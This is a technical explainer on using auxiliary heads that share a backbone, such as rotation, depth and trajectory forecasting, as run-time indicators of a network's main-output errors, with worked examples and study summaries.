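# Using auxiliary prediction heads as error indicators for a model's main output

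## Backbones, heads and how one error can indicate another

A neural network can produce several outputs from one set of internal features. A driving network, for example, may use a single camera image to give every pixel both a label, such as road, car or pedestrian, and a distance. Fog or a dirty lens tends to damage both outputs. If the damage is easier to notice in the distances than in the labels, engineers can use errors in the distances as a warning that the labels are probably wrong too. Monitors of this kind exist for image classifiers, driving systems, robots and language models. How far to trust such a monitor depends on how often the two kinds of error occur on the same inputs.

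The backbone is the part of the network whose features all the outputs share. A head is a small module that turns those features into one output. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) describes a driving network in which one backbone feeds separate heads for pixel labels, individual objects and depth. A head can be as small as a single linear layer. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, studied an image classifier whose backbone reduces a picture to 512 numbers and whose head is a linear layer that converts them into scores for ten classes.

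The backbone computes features z = b(x) from an input x, the labelling head computes h(z), and the depth head computes g(z). In the simplest design, each head receives only z. Training adjusts the backbone to reduce the sum of the two heads' losses, so both tasks shape z.

The main output, here the pixel labels, is what the system exists to provide and where the monitor should catch errors. An auxiliary task is any other task that a head performs on the same backbone, such as estimating depth.

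### Three kinds of indicator

An auxiliary task is checkable if its right answer is available at run time without human labels. For example, a monitor can rotate an image by 90 degrees and compare the angle a head predicts with the known rotation. It can check depth predictions in the same way if the car also carries a laser scanner.

A disagreement signal is a score that rises when outputs that should be compatible are not, for instance when a model labels a patch "sky" but places it four metres away. It can be computed without knowing the right answer. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) say that for such a comparison to work, the second predictor must agree with the main one where the main one is right and disagree where it is wrong. They found agreement fairly easy to achieve in practice. Disagreement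 is harder because the second predictor can make similar mistakes.

An error-predicting head estimates from the backbone's features whether the main output is wrong, without needing a side task. Engineers train it on cases where the main output succeeded or failed. In robotics, *FARM* (2026) applies this to a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. It freezes the world model and trains only a small readout on the model's internal states, using failure labels.

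### Why the errors coincide, and when they do not

The usual argument for a link is that the errors have a common cause. An unfamiliar or degraded input produces poor features, and both heads fail because they depend on those features. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, give this as a likely reason that rotation accuracy and classification accuracy fall together in their experiments.

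In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give some evidence about what "poor features" means. They measured the internal signals of trained networks while rotating the inputs or adding noise. The signal shrank in the later layers because the features of unfamiliar inputs lined up less well with the weights that read them, leaving mostly the network's built-in constants. The output therefore drifted towards the best answer one could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier means the class frequencies of the training data. They saw this drift on eight image and text datasets, but not with adversarial inputs (inputs with small changes designed to fool a network).

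Their networks had one output each, so extending this to two heads is an inference. It is a small one, because if z carries little signal, h(z) and g(z) should both move towards a constant. Even then, they need not both be wrong. Road is a very common label in street scenes, so a labelling head that falls back on common labels will still get many road pixels right.

Errors in different outputs can also occur together because the image itself is difficult, even without a shared backbone. *See Yourself in Others* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2021) used separate networks for labelling, depth and surface direction. Adding the uncertainty of the depth and surface-direction estimates still raised the correlation between predicted and actual labelling errors from 0.494 to 0.649.

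A common cause of error makes a disagreement signal less reliable, however. Suppose glare leads both heads to treat the white side of a lorry as open sky. One head labels it "sky" and the other predicts a very large depth. This is a shared failure, and the signal misses it because the two outputs agree.

The argument also does not apply when z is good but the labelling head assigns the wrong label, since that gives no reason to expect an error from the depth head. Hu and colleagues tried to count such cases. They fitted a map from their classifier's features to those of CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions, and looked at pictures that CLIP labelled correctly and the classifier did not. They attributed an error to the backbone if CLIP's labelling step gave the translated features a different label from CLIP's own features, and to the head if the label was the same. By this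 measure, about 40% of ordinary misclassifications came from the backbone and about 60% from the head. For adversarial inputs, 90% came from the backbone.

This result comes from one small classifier, and the split depends on how faithful the fitted map is. If the split is accurate, an auxiliary head that failed on every backbone error would catch about 40% of the ordinary mistakes, plus a few by coincidence.

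The split varies widely between models. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) sorts 200 errors from each of several vision-language models on a test of yes/no questions about images. In 74% of LLaVA's errors, the relevant content was present in the model's internal layers. None of LLaVA's errors were failures of perception, compared with half of InternVL3's.

Features can also serve one task and fail another. In *Hard Pixel Mining for Depth Privileged Semantic Segmentation*, Gu, Niu and colleagues (2019) expected labelling errors and depth errors to rise together, but they also show a cushion that a standard network labelled as a pillow where the predicted depth was correct. Cushions and pillows look alike and lie at similar distances, so the depth doesn't reveal the mistake.

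### A worked example

Suppose a network processes 10,000 inputs. The main output is wrong on 1,000 of them, the auxiliary output is wrong on 1,500, and both are wrong on 600. A monitor checks the auxiliary output and raises an alarm whenever that output is wrong.

| | Auxiliary wrong (alarm) | Auxiliary right (no alarm) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output wrong | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Main output right | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
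| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

If the errors were independent, we would expect 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 150 joint errors. There are 600, four times as many. The correlation between the two errors is (0.06 − 0.10 × 0.15) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 0.42.

Precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is 600 of 1,500, or 40%. Recall, the share of the main output's errors that the alarm catches, is 600 of 1,000, or 60%. When the alarm is silent, the main output is still wrong on 400 of 8,500 inputs, or 4.7%, so an error is more than eight times as likely when the alarm is raised. The alarm is correct on 87% of inputs, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 90%.

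AUROC, the most common summary in this field, is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score here has only two levels, so ties are common. An error scores higher than a correct output with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and ties with it with probability 0.42, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75.

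A monitor is calibrated if the error risks it reports match how often errors occur. If this one reports a 40% risk with each alarm and a 4.7% risk otherwise, calibration requires errors in 40% of the cases with an alarm and 4.7% of the cases without one.

The monitor's reported risks may stop matching actual error rates under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit a model or monitor and the data it meets in use. Suppose a foggy week raises the main output's error rate from 10% to 30%, while the alarm still catches 60% of errors and still goes off on 10% of correct outputs. The risk of error is now 72% after an alarm and 16% without one, and the second figure is more than three times what the monitor reports. The AUROC is still 0.75, so it doesn't reveal the change. Real shifts can also weaken the link between the auxiliary head's errors and the main output's errors.

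### Batches and single outputs

The table does not show why the 600 errors coincide. Suppose fog fully explains it. Of the 10,000 inputs, 1,000 are foggy, and on these the main output is wrong 70% of the time and the auxiliary 82.5%. On the 9,000 clear inputs, the rates are 3.3% and 7.5%. If the errors are independent within each group, we expect 577.5 joint errors in fog and 22.5 in clear weather, for a total of 600, and all the other figures in the table match too. But the alarm is useless among the foggy inputs, because the main output is wrong on 70% of them whether the auxiliary is right or wrong.

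The same auxiliary head would be excellent for estimating the main output's accuracy on a large unlabelled batch. As the share of foggy inputs changes between batches, the main error rate remains 0.89 times the auxiliary error rate, minus 3.3 percentage points. Someone who knew this relationship could calculate the main error rate from the auxiliary one. Deng and colleagues use rotation prediction in this way to estimate accuracy over whole test sets. A strong correlation across test sets is therefore weak evidence that the head can identify individual errors.

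Chen and colleagues define accuracy estimation as producing one number close to the model's true accuracy on a set of inputs. They define error detection as identifying which of those inputs the model got wrong, and call it the more challenging task. If a model got 1,000 of 10,000 inputs wrong, a monitor that flagged 1,000 inputs the model got right would estimate its accuracy perfectly, at 90%, but detect none of the errors.

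Published AUROCs often mix a predictor's ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones with its ability to tell failed attempts from successful ones at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined monitors for language-model agents, which carry out programming and other jobs in many steps. In their example, from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives each attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but exactly 0.50 within either task, because every attempt at the same task gets the same number.

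Their data show the same pattern on a large scale. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUROC were between different tasks or different agents, and a predictor based on difficulty alone reached 0.945. Early in a run, actual monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 at telling failing from successful attempts at the same task, whereas stopping runs early became worthwhile only at roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The signal got stronger later in the run.

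The gap was smaller for the robot readout in *FARM*, which was trained on seven tasks. Its AUROC was about 0.85 when averaged over tasks and 0.90 when pooled.

Internal signals of difficulty raise the same problem. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder questions concentrate a language model's final internal activations in fewer dimensions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, their measures of concentration had absolute correlations above 0.89 with the five difficulty levels, but they report that the effect is noisy on individual examples.

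How much this matters depends on the decision. Detecting fog is enough for a car that only has to slow down in it, but choosing which foggy images to discard requires a signal that tracks how the main output's error varies from one foggy image to the next.

### Helping in training is a different matter

Engineers mostly add auxiliary tasks because training on them can improve the main output, not because they can indicate its errors. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a task that helps in this way must be closely related to the main one and will therefore fail along with it.

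They analyse a student network that learns to reproduce a fixed teacher network from random inputs with noisy labels. The main and auxiliary outputs read the same hidden units through different output weights. The correlation ρ between those weights measures how related the tasks are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Training minimises the main loss plus β times the auxiliary loss. For a linear network and a small learning rate, the main error settles at

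ε = ε₀ × [1 − ρ² β(1 − β)/(1 + β)]

where ε₀ is the error without the auxiliary task. The best weight is β = √2 − 1, about 0.41, however related the tasks are, and the improvement is at most 17%. At β = 1, where both losses count equally, the improvement is zero even for identical tasks. With identical tasks, the auxiliary labels help to average out the noise, but the extra loss also acts like a higher learning rate, which lets more noise in. At equal weights these effects cancel.

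Milanesio and colleagues do not discuss whether the two outputs fail on the same inputs, but their equations for the linear network imply that, at equal weights, the correlation between the two errors is ρ. An auxiliary task identical to the main one would therefore indicate the main output's errors perfectly but would not help training at all. The model is narrow, since the inputs never shift and the student can learn the teacher exactly, so the only errors are those left by noisy training. Even so, it shows that how much an auxiliary task helps training does not measure how well its errors indicate the main output's errors.

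Training on an auxiliary task can even make the main output worse. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) shows street scenes where training on disparity, a stand-in for depth, made the pixel labels less accurate. When Deng and colleagues replaced rotation with jigsaw puzzles, the head's accuracy had a correlation above 0.95 with classification accuracy across test sets, but training on the puzzles lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two percentage points.

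## Checking an auxiliary task whose answer is known at run time

When the answer to an auxiliary task is known at run time, a monitor can measure the auxiliary head's errors directly. It can therefore catch a case like the white lorry, where both heads were wrong but agreed. The monitor still has to convert a known auxiliary error into an estimate of the main output's error, using a conversion that engineers must fit on labelled data in advance.

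### The procedure, with rotated images

Deng and colleagues worked out the basic procedure for image classifiers in 2021. It has five steps.

1. Choose an auxiliary task whose labels cost nothing. Deng and colleagues turned each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a head to predict the angle. They wanted a task that barely changed the network and left the classifier's accuracy intact. Colourisation, in which a network predicts the colours of a grey image, failed this test because removing the colours made the classifier's training unstable.
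2. Attach a head and train both tasks together. The rotation head is a single linear layer next to the classification layer. The loss is L = L_class + L_rot. The first term is the classifier's usual cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right class. The second is the rotation head's cross-entropy, averaged over the four rotated copies.
3. Make many shifted test sets. Take a labelled test set and distort its pictures in a different way for each new set. A blurred dog is still a dog, so the labels carry over.
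4. Measure both accuracies on every set and fit a line, a_class = w₁ × a_rot + w₀. Deng and colleagues used a form of regression that limits the influence of outlying sets.
5. For a new unlabelled batch, rotate every image four ways, compute the rotation accuracy and read the classification accuracy off the line.

The researchers made 500 shifted sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took 75 from a standard benchmark, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, and made the other 425 by combining three randomly chosen changes, such as sharpening or altered brightness. They also made 500 sets from 12 classes of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 1,000 by placing handwritten digits from MNIST on photographic backgrounds. The line has only two parameters, and its estimates were fairly stable once they used more than 200 sets.

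Across the shifted sets, rotation accuracy and classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.977 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on COCO. The backbone made little difference on CIFAR-10, where five networks gave correlations between 0.975 and 0.990. With 100 classes instead of ten, the correlation ranged from 0.91 to 0.95.

### How accurate the estimates are on new data

Deng and colleagues then applied each fitted line to real data sets that had played no part in the fit.

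| Classifier trained on | New test set | True accuracy (%) | Estimate (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | 23.06 | 24.84 | +1.78 |
| MNIST | USPS (handwritten digits) | 65.52 | 53.10 | −12.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 88.15 | 91.89 | +3.74 |
| COCO | Caltech | 92.61 | 90.70 | −1.91 |
| COCO | Pascal | 86.43 | 89.29 | +2.86 |
| COCO | ImageNet | 87.83 | 90.98 | +3.15 |

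Most of these errors are small, but so are most of the differences in accuracy that the method had to detect. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy fell 6.6 points from about 94.8% on the original test set, but the line predicted a fall of only 2.9 points. Counting the images on which the classifier's top probability exceeded 0.9 gave an estimate within 1.3 points of the true accuracy. However, the same threshold gave estimates that were off by about 25 points on the two digit sets, and nobody can pick the right threshold without labels.

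The results are similar for the three data sets in the COCO group. The estimates have a root-mean-square error of 2.68 points, while the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.65 points, so assigning all three sets their average accuracy would have worked equally well. The line also ranks ImageNet as the easiest set, when Caltech was. Its estimates were correct in putting accuracy at around 90%, but they did not reliably distinguish the three sets.

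A likely reason is that the shifted sets are made by distorting images, which changes how the images look but not the objects in them or the mix of classes. A new data set usually differs in those too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar weakness in label-free performance estimation generally. Most methods assume that only the inputs shift and that the relation between inputs and correct labels stays fixed, but in the settings the paper addresses, changes in the population and faults in the data occur together.

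Deng and colleagues acknowledge that rotation prediction also works poorly for objects with no natural upright position, such as balls and aeroplanes seen from certain angles. Even a person could not tell how far these images had been turned. Suppose the head is right on 90% of ordinary images and 25% of these, which is chance. If their share of a batch rises from 5% to 20%, rotation accuracy falls from about 87% to 77%. If the line used to estimate classification accuracy from rotation accuracy has a slope of 1, the estimate also falls by almost ten points, although the classifier may be doing just as well as before.

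Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, retested rotation with other networks and 18 kinds of corruption. Averaged over three networks, rotation accuracy explained 82% of the variation in test error on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100 (correlations of about 0.90 and 0.93). The classifier's average confidence did better on both. After fitting a line to each method, they found a correlation of 0.67 between the residuals. Rotation accuracy and average confidence therefore tended to miss in the same direction, so combining them would add less than their separate scores suggest.

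Their own method needs no extra head. It uses the classifier to label the new images, trains a new network on those labels, and measures how far its weights are from those of a reference network. This explained 94% and 97% of the variation, and its errors were almost uncorrelated with rotation's (0.03). It works poorly with fewer than about 1,000 images.

Most later work on classifiers has taken the same approach. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, give each new image the classifier's own label if its confidence is high and a random label otherwise. They then compute how strongly training on these labels would change the last layer's weights. Larger changes go with lower accuracy over the whole test set. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare 12 scores that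 need only the classifier's ordinary outputs. The most robust was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a table of these outputs with one row per image and one column per class. It is large when individual predictions are confident and the predictions across the batch cover many classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues object that methods based on self-supervised tasks or on agreement between classifiers often require several models or a changed architecture.

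An engineer who only wants to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a batch of images therefore has little reason to add a rotation head today. There is more reason to add a checkable task when the check uses information that the network does not have.

### Depth checked against a laser scanner

A car with a laser scanner (LiDAR) can check depth predictions at run time because the scanner measures the true distance for some of the camera's pixels. In *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, Klingner, Bär and colleagues (2021) used the accuracy of a network's depth predictions to estimate how well it was labelling the pixels of each camera image. The network predicts depth from the camera alone. Depth accuracy is the share of the measured pixels on which the prediction is within a factor of 1.25 of the measured distance.

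To score the labels, they used mean intersection over union. For each class, one counts the pixels that both the prediction and the truth assign to that class and divides by the pixels that at least one of them assigns to it. The score is the average over classes. A quadratic curve then converts depth accuracy into an estimated labelling score:

estimated score = θ₀ + θ₁ × depth accuracy + θ₂ × (depth accuracy)²

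Klingner and colleagues fitted the three coefficients on 50 street images and tested the result on 150 others. They degraded the images with two kinds of random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack, at 12 strengths. These disturbances are substitutes for fog, darkness or a dirty lens, which the study did not test.

#### How much of the network to share

They compared networks in which the two tasks shared no layers, only the backbone, or the backbone and some layers of the heads. The last column gives the average gap between the estimated and actual labelling scores.

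| Shared parts | Labelling score on clean images | Correlation with depth accuracy | Average error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.97 | 0.67 | 7.55 |
| Backbone | 39.43 | 0.84 | 5.33 |
| Backbone + 1 head layer | 40.79 | 0.82 | 5.87 |
| Backbone + 2 head layers | 38.71 | 0.82 | 5.67 |
| Backbone + 3 head layers | 35.80 | 0.83 | 4.96 |
| Backbone + 4 head layers | 33.94 | 0.88 | 4.07 |

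Sharing the backbone improved both the labels and the estimate. Also sharing four head layers reduced the estimate's error further, but it lowered the labelling score by 5.5 points, perhaps because too few layers remained for each task to learn its own features. Part of the reduction in error arises because a network with a lower best score has a narrower range of scores, which are easier to estimate. Relative to the clean score, the error fell only from 13.5% to 12.0%. Klingner and colleagues chose to share only the backbone.

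The order of training matters too. Training both tasks at once gave a labelling score of 37.51 and an estimate that was off by 6.01 points. Training the labelling network first, then the depth head on a frozen backbone, and then everything together improved both results. This is the version in the table.

One of their intermediate versions isolates the effect of sharing. They trained the labelling network alone, froze it and added only a depth head. The labelling score was 34.97, the same as with two separate networks, because the added head cannot alter the labels, but the correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.86 and the error fell from 7.55 to 4.45 points. A depth head that uses the labelling network's features is therefore a much better indicator of its errors than an independent depth network. It is also the option that needs the least training for a team that already has a working network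 and does not want to retrain it.

#### Averaging over frames

Because a single image gives a noisy estimate, Klingner and colleagues averaged the estimates over several frames and compared the result with the average labelling score over the same frames. Using 11 frames reduced the average error from 5.33 to 3.02 points. The frames have to be far enough apart to show different scenes, which they calculated to be about ten seconds. The window is centred on the frame of interest, so the 11-frame estimate arrives 50 seconds late. Using three frames gave an error of 3.88 points with a delay of ten seconds.

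More frames helped less and less. The root-mean-square error was 7.01 points with one frame, 3.77 with 11 and 3.34 with 101, where the delay exceeds eight minutes. For N frames, all their figures lie close to

RMSE² = 3.3² + 6.2²/N

The first term is error that every frame in the window shares, for example because one kind of noise damages the labels more than the curve predicts. Averaging does not remove this error, so a team could reduce it only with a better curve or indicator. The second term is error that differs from image to image and averages out.

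The 50-second figure assumes that the video frames differ enough from one another. Because labelled street videos are scarce, Klingner and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen test images and used simulated videos to work out how far apart real frames would need to be. In three of the five simulated videos, which showed a monotonous motorway or a car that hardly moved, the frames stayed too similar even at long intervals. The disturbance must also last for the whole window, as it does at nightfall. For a car driving into a tunnel, the single-frame estimate is necessary.

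### A strong correlation across conditions can hide a weak one within them

Klingner and colleagues were surprised to find that the depth and labelling scores were hardly correlated on undisturbed images. They conclude that their method relies on the two outputs getting worse together as the disturbance grows, not on any link between the scores of ordinary images.

The earlier fog example had the same pattern. A small invented data set, with four images in each of three conditions, shows how this pattern affects a fitted line.

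| Condition | Depth accuracy of the four images (%) | Labelling score of the four images | Correlation within the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84, 84, 92, 92 | 36, 44, 36, 44 | 0 |
| Some noise | 66, 66, 74, 74 | 21, 29, 21, 29 | 0 |
| Heavy noise | 48, 48, 56, 56 | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 |

Over all 12 images, the correlation is 0.92, because noise lowers both averages. A line fitted to all 12 predicts a labelling score of 35.9 for a clean image with a depth accuracy of 84% and 42.1 for one with 92%, but the real average is 40 in both cases. On the clean images, the line has a root-mean-square error of 5.2 points, while always predicting 40 would give an error of 4 points.

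The pooled correlation also depends on which conditions the tester includes. Without the heavy noise, it falls from 0.92 to 0.81, though the indicator is unchanged. Klingner and colleagues chose their 12 strengths to cover the whole range of labelling scores, which is sensible for fitting a curve but makes the correlation higher than it would be on a typical day's driving. Testers can address this by reporting the correlation within each condition as well as the pooled one.

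### Scoring one input by forecasting the past

Rotation prediction is too coarse for judging single inputs, because the head can get between zero and four angles right on each image, which gives only five possible scores. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses a task that gives a continuous score. Its main model forecasts a vehicle's motion over the next few seconds from the vehicle's recent path and the surrounding scene. The recent path, unlike the future one, is already known when the model makes its prediction.

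The monitor adds a second head to the forecasting model and keeps the backbone frozen, so the main forecast does not change. In the first data set, the model normally receives a path of 25 points. The monitor stretches the first 12 points to that length by interpolation and feeds them to the backbone, and the new head predicts the remaining 13. The head outputs a probability distribution over paths, in the form of a weighted mixture of Gaussians. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this distribution assigns to the path the vehicle actually took.

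The obvious alarm score is the loss itself, but it was almost useless. De Vita and colleagues tested it on Shifts, a collection of drives recorded in several cities, where the test data include two new cities as well as rain, sleet and snow. The loss separated familiar from shifted scenes with an AUROC of 51%. They then used the length of the loss's gradient:

S = ‖∂L/∂h‖

Here h is the vector of features that enters the new head's last layer. S measures how sharply the loss would change if those features changed slightly. With this score, the AUROC rose to 71.3%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The choice of layer matters a great deal. The gradient with respect to the backbone's output gave 60.2%, and the gradient with respect to all parameters gave 58.7%.

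A simplified head suggests why the two scores differ. Suppose it predicts one position μ with an uncertainty σ, and the vehicle was really at x. Apart from a constant, the loss is (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ, and its gradient with respect to μ has the size |x − μ|/σ². For a vehicle whose path is hard to predict, the head might be off by 2 metres and report an uncertainty of 2 metres, which gives a loss of 1.19 and a gradient of 0.5. For a second vehicle, the head is off by 0.5 metres but reports an uncertainty of 0.25 metres. The loss is lower, at 0.61, but the gradient is 8. The gradient is a better sign of an unfamiliar scene because it is high where the head is confident and wrong, while the loss is high wherever motion is hard to predict, even if the head reports a suitably large uncertainty.

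The AUROC of 71.3% measures how well the score detects shift, not how well it detects errors. The score counts as correct when it is higher for a drive in Tel Aviv than for one in Moscow, however accurate the main forecast was in either. Many forecasts in a new city are accurate and some in a familiar city are badly wrong, so a monitor for errors needs a separate test in which the labels record the size of the forecast error.

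Larger gradients also do not always indicate unfamiliar inputs. In a second data set, Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres, such as left turns, from training and used them as the unfamiliar cases. They report AUROCs between 70% and 79%, but the unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones. They suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much data. An engineer who treats large gradients as a warning would then flag the wrong inputs, and would need labelled examples to notice. Xie and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which familiar inputs usually had larger gradients, though for a different loss.

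De Vita and colleagues came closer to detecting real failures in a driving simulator. They trained a monitor on 10,000 episodes without a collision and tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a crash, using the score from one second before impact. The table compares its AUROC with those of two other methods. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the path, and its score is the reconstruction error. An isolation forest scores inputs by how easy they are to separate from the rest.

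| Method | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the past | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 64.3% | 85.1% |
| Isolation forest | 99.1% | 67.9% | 91.1% |

Merging is too easy a test to separate the methods, but the lead at intersections is large. The monitor is a separate network that takes the motion as input, not the features of the program that drives the car. The results therefore support using the auxiliary task and the gradient score, but they do not show that a planner's own features can predict its mistakes.

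### Robots that compare predicted and observed frames

A world action model, a recent type of robot controller, predicts the camera images for the next few seconds and produces a sequence of actions to go with them. The actions are its main output, and the predicted images are an auxiliary output that can be checked against the camera's actual images moments later. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a growing number of monitors that compare the predicted and actual images while the robot moves.

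The size of the difference between predicted and observed images can be a poor guide to whether a robot's plan is failing. A predicted image may contain harmless flaws, and a cup a centimetre from its expected place may not matter, but a grasp that has slipped slightly may change few pixels and still ruin the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, measured how such comparisons affect task success. Their robot plans 64 actions at a time, and a monitor decides at intervals whether to continue or make a new plan. On 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes, the robot succeeded 87.4% of the time when it carried out every plan in full. When the monitor used a simple similarity score between predicted and observed images, success fell to 85.1% with raw pixels and 85.4% with internal features.

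A trained monitor raised the success rate to 88.2%. It receives the predicted images, the current camera image, the planned actions and a representation of the instruction, and it estimates whether the next actions will still work. Its training data consist of successful runs, failed runs and deliberately corrupted actions. On the five hardest tasks, the success rate was 74.0% with no monitor, 76.4% with the full monitor, and 71.6% when Wang and colleagues withheld the predicted images from the monitor. The predicted images therefore give the monitor useful information.

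Over about 2,000 episodes, the monitor's outputs predicted final failure with an AUROC of 0.786. Where the monitor signalled a need for a new plan, 77.8% of matching runs without a monitor failed, compared with 31.6% where it signalled that the current plan could continue. On six tasks with a physical two-armed robot, the success rate rose from 61.7% with full plans to 75.0% with the monitor.

*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) reports much higher detection figures with a different model and benchmark. Each threshold in its comparison allows alarms on about 5% of successful episodes.

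| Detector | AUROC | Average precision | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference from the predicted image | 0.956 | 0.472 | 67.6% |
| Feature difference from the predicted image | 0.944 | 0.401 | 73.5% |
| Classifier that sees only the observed image | 0.935 | 0.664 | 67.6% |
| Trained comparison with the predicted image | 0.992 | 0.781 | 97.1% |

Average precision, the precision averaged over all levels of recall, separates the detectors far more clearly than AUROC does. The robot fails in only 2.15% of episodes, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If a detector catches 97.1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes, only about 30% of its alarms are correct.

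The figures are less reliable than they look, for two reasons. First, all the percentages in the last column are multiples of 1/34, which suggests that the test contained only about 34 failures. The gap between the best detector and the next would then be eight episodes. Second, the score for each episode is the highest value reached at any point. Failed episodes tend to run until time is up, so they have more chances to produce a high score, including after the failure has become obvious. The AUROC therefore does not show how early the warning comes.

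Good detection barely improved the robot's success rate. When the alarm went off, a vision-language model compared the predicted image with the current one and wrote a short instruction for restoring the expected state, such as picking up a dropped bottle. This raised success from 97.85% to 98.10%, or ten more episodes in 4,000. On a harder version of the benchmark, success rose from 72.60% to 72.98%, or about six more episodes in 1,698. Simply making a new plan after each alarm removed 3.3% of the failures on the first benchmark and none on the second. Qin and colleagues attribute this to training on successful demonstrations, which leaves the model unable to plan reliably from unfamiliar states.

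Comparing predictions with observations also fails to detect a bad plan that the robot carries out perfectly, because it only detects departures from the plan. If the model predicts that the robot will pick up the wrong cup, and the robot does so, every predicted frame matches the observed one. Some designs therefore take their predictions from a second network. *Foresight* (2026) feeds the robot's proposed actions into a separate world model and trains a failure detector on features of the future that this model predicts. The detector can then learn that a plan tends to end badly even when the robot follows it exactly, and it can be used with several robot controllers. The drawbacks are that this design needs a second large network and that the detector no longer receives the features the controller was using when it made its mistake.

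## Comparing the heads with one another when no answer is known

Often no part of the right answer is available at run time, but a monitor can still compare the outputs with one another. If one head labels an image "cat" and another labels it "dog", at least one of them is wrong. With three heads and one strong assumption, the rates at which the heads agree determine how often each is wrong.

### From agreement rates to error rates

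Suppose three heads answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. Their error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃ are unknown. The agreement rate a₁₂, the share of inputs on which heads 1 and 2 give the same answer, can be counted without labels. Since there are only two possible answers, two heads agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

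a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a product with one factor for each head:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Multiplying the two equations that contain e₁ and dividing by the third cancels the factors for heads 2 and 3 and leaves (1 − 2e₁)². Therefore

e₁ = ½ × [1 − √((2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1))]

and the same steps give e₂ and e₃. Taking the positive root assumes that every head is right more than half the time. Without that assumption, the agreement rates would fit equally well if each head were wrong exactly where it is right.

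Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived this solution in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). Earlier researchers had used agreement to bound error rates or to estimate the average error of two predictors, but few had tried to estimate each predictor's error rate.

Suppose the true error rates are 10%, 20% and 20%. Head 1 then agrees with each of the others on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of inputs, and heads 2 and 3 agree on 68%. The three factors on the left-hand side are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. The square root is √(0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36) = 0.8, so e₁ = 10%, which matches the true rate. The same calculation gives 20% for the other two heads.

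With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, the estimate of e₁ would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the inputs had labels. Unlabelled inputs are usually easy enough to collect that a larger sample can make up the difference.

### What happens when the heads fail together

Now suppose that all three heads fail together on 5% of inputs and err independently on the other 95%, while their overall error rates stay at 10%, 20% and 20%.

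| | Independent errors | 5% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of head 1 with head 2 or 3 | 74.0% | 81.6% |
| Agreement of heads 2 and 3 | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| Estimated error of head 1 (true value 10%) | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| Estimated error of heads 2 and 3 (true value 20%) | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| Risk that head 1 is wrong when all three agree | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Share of head 1's errors on which all three agree | 4% | 51% |

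The method now underestimates each error rate by about five points, because it counts the shared failures as successes. More data would not help, because the heads agree just as much when they all give the same wrong answer as when they are all right.

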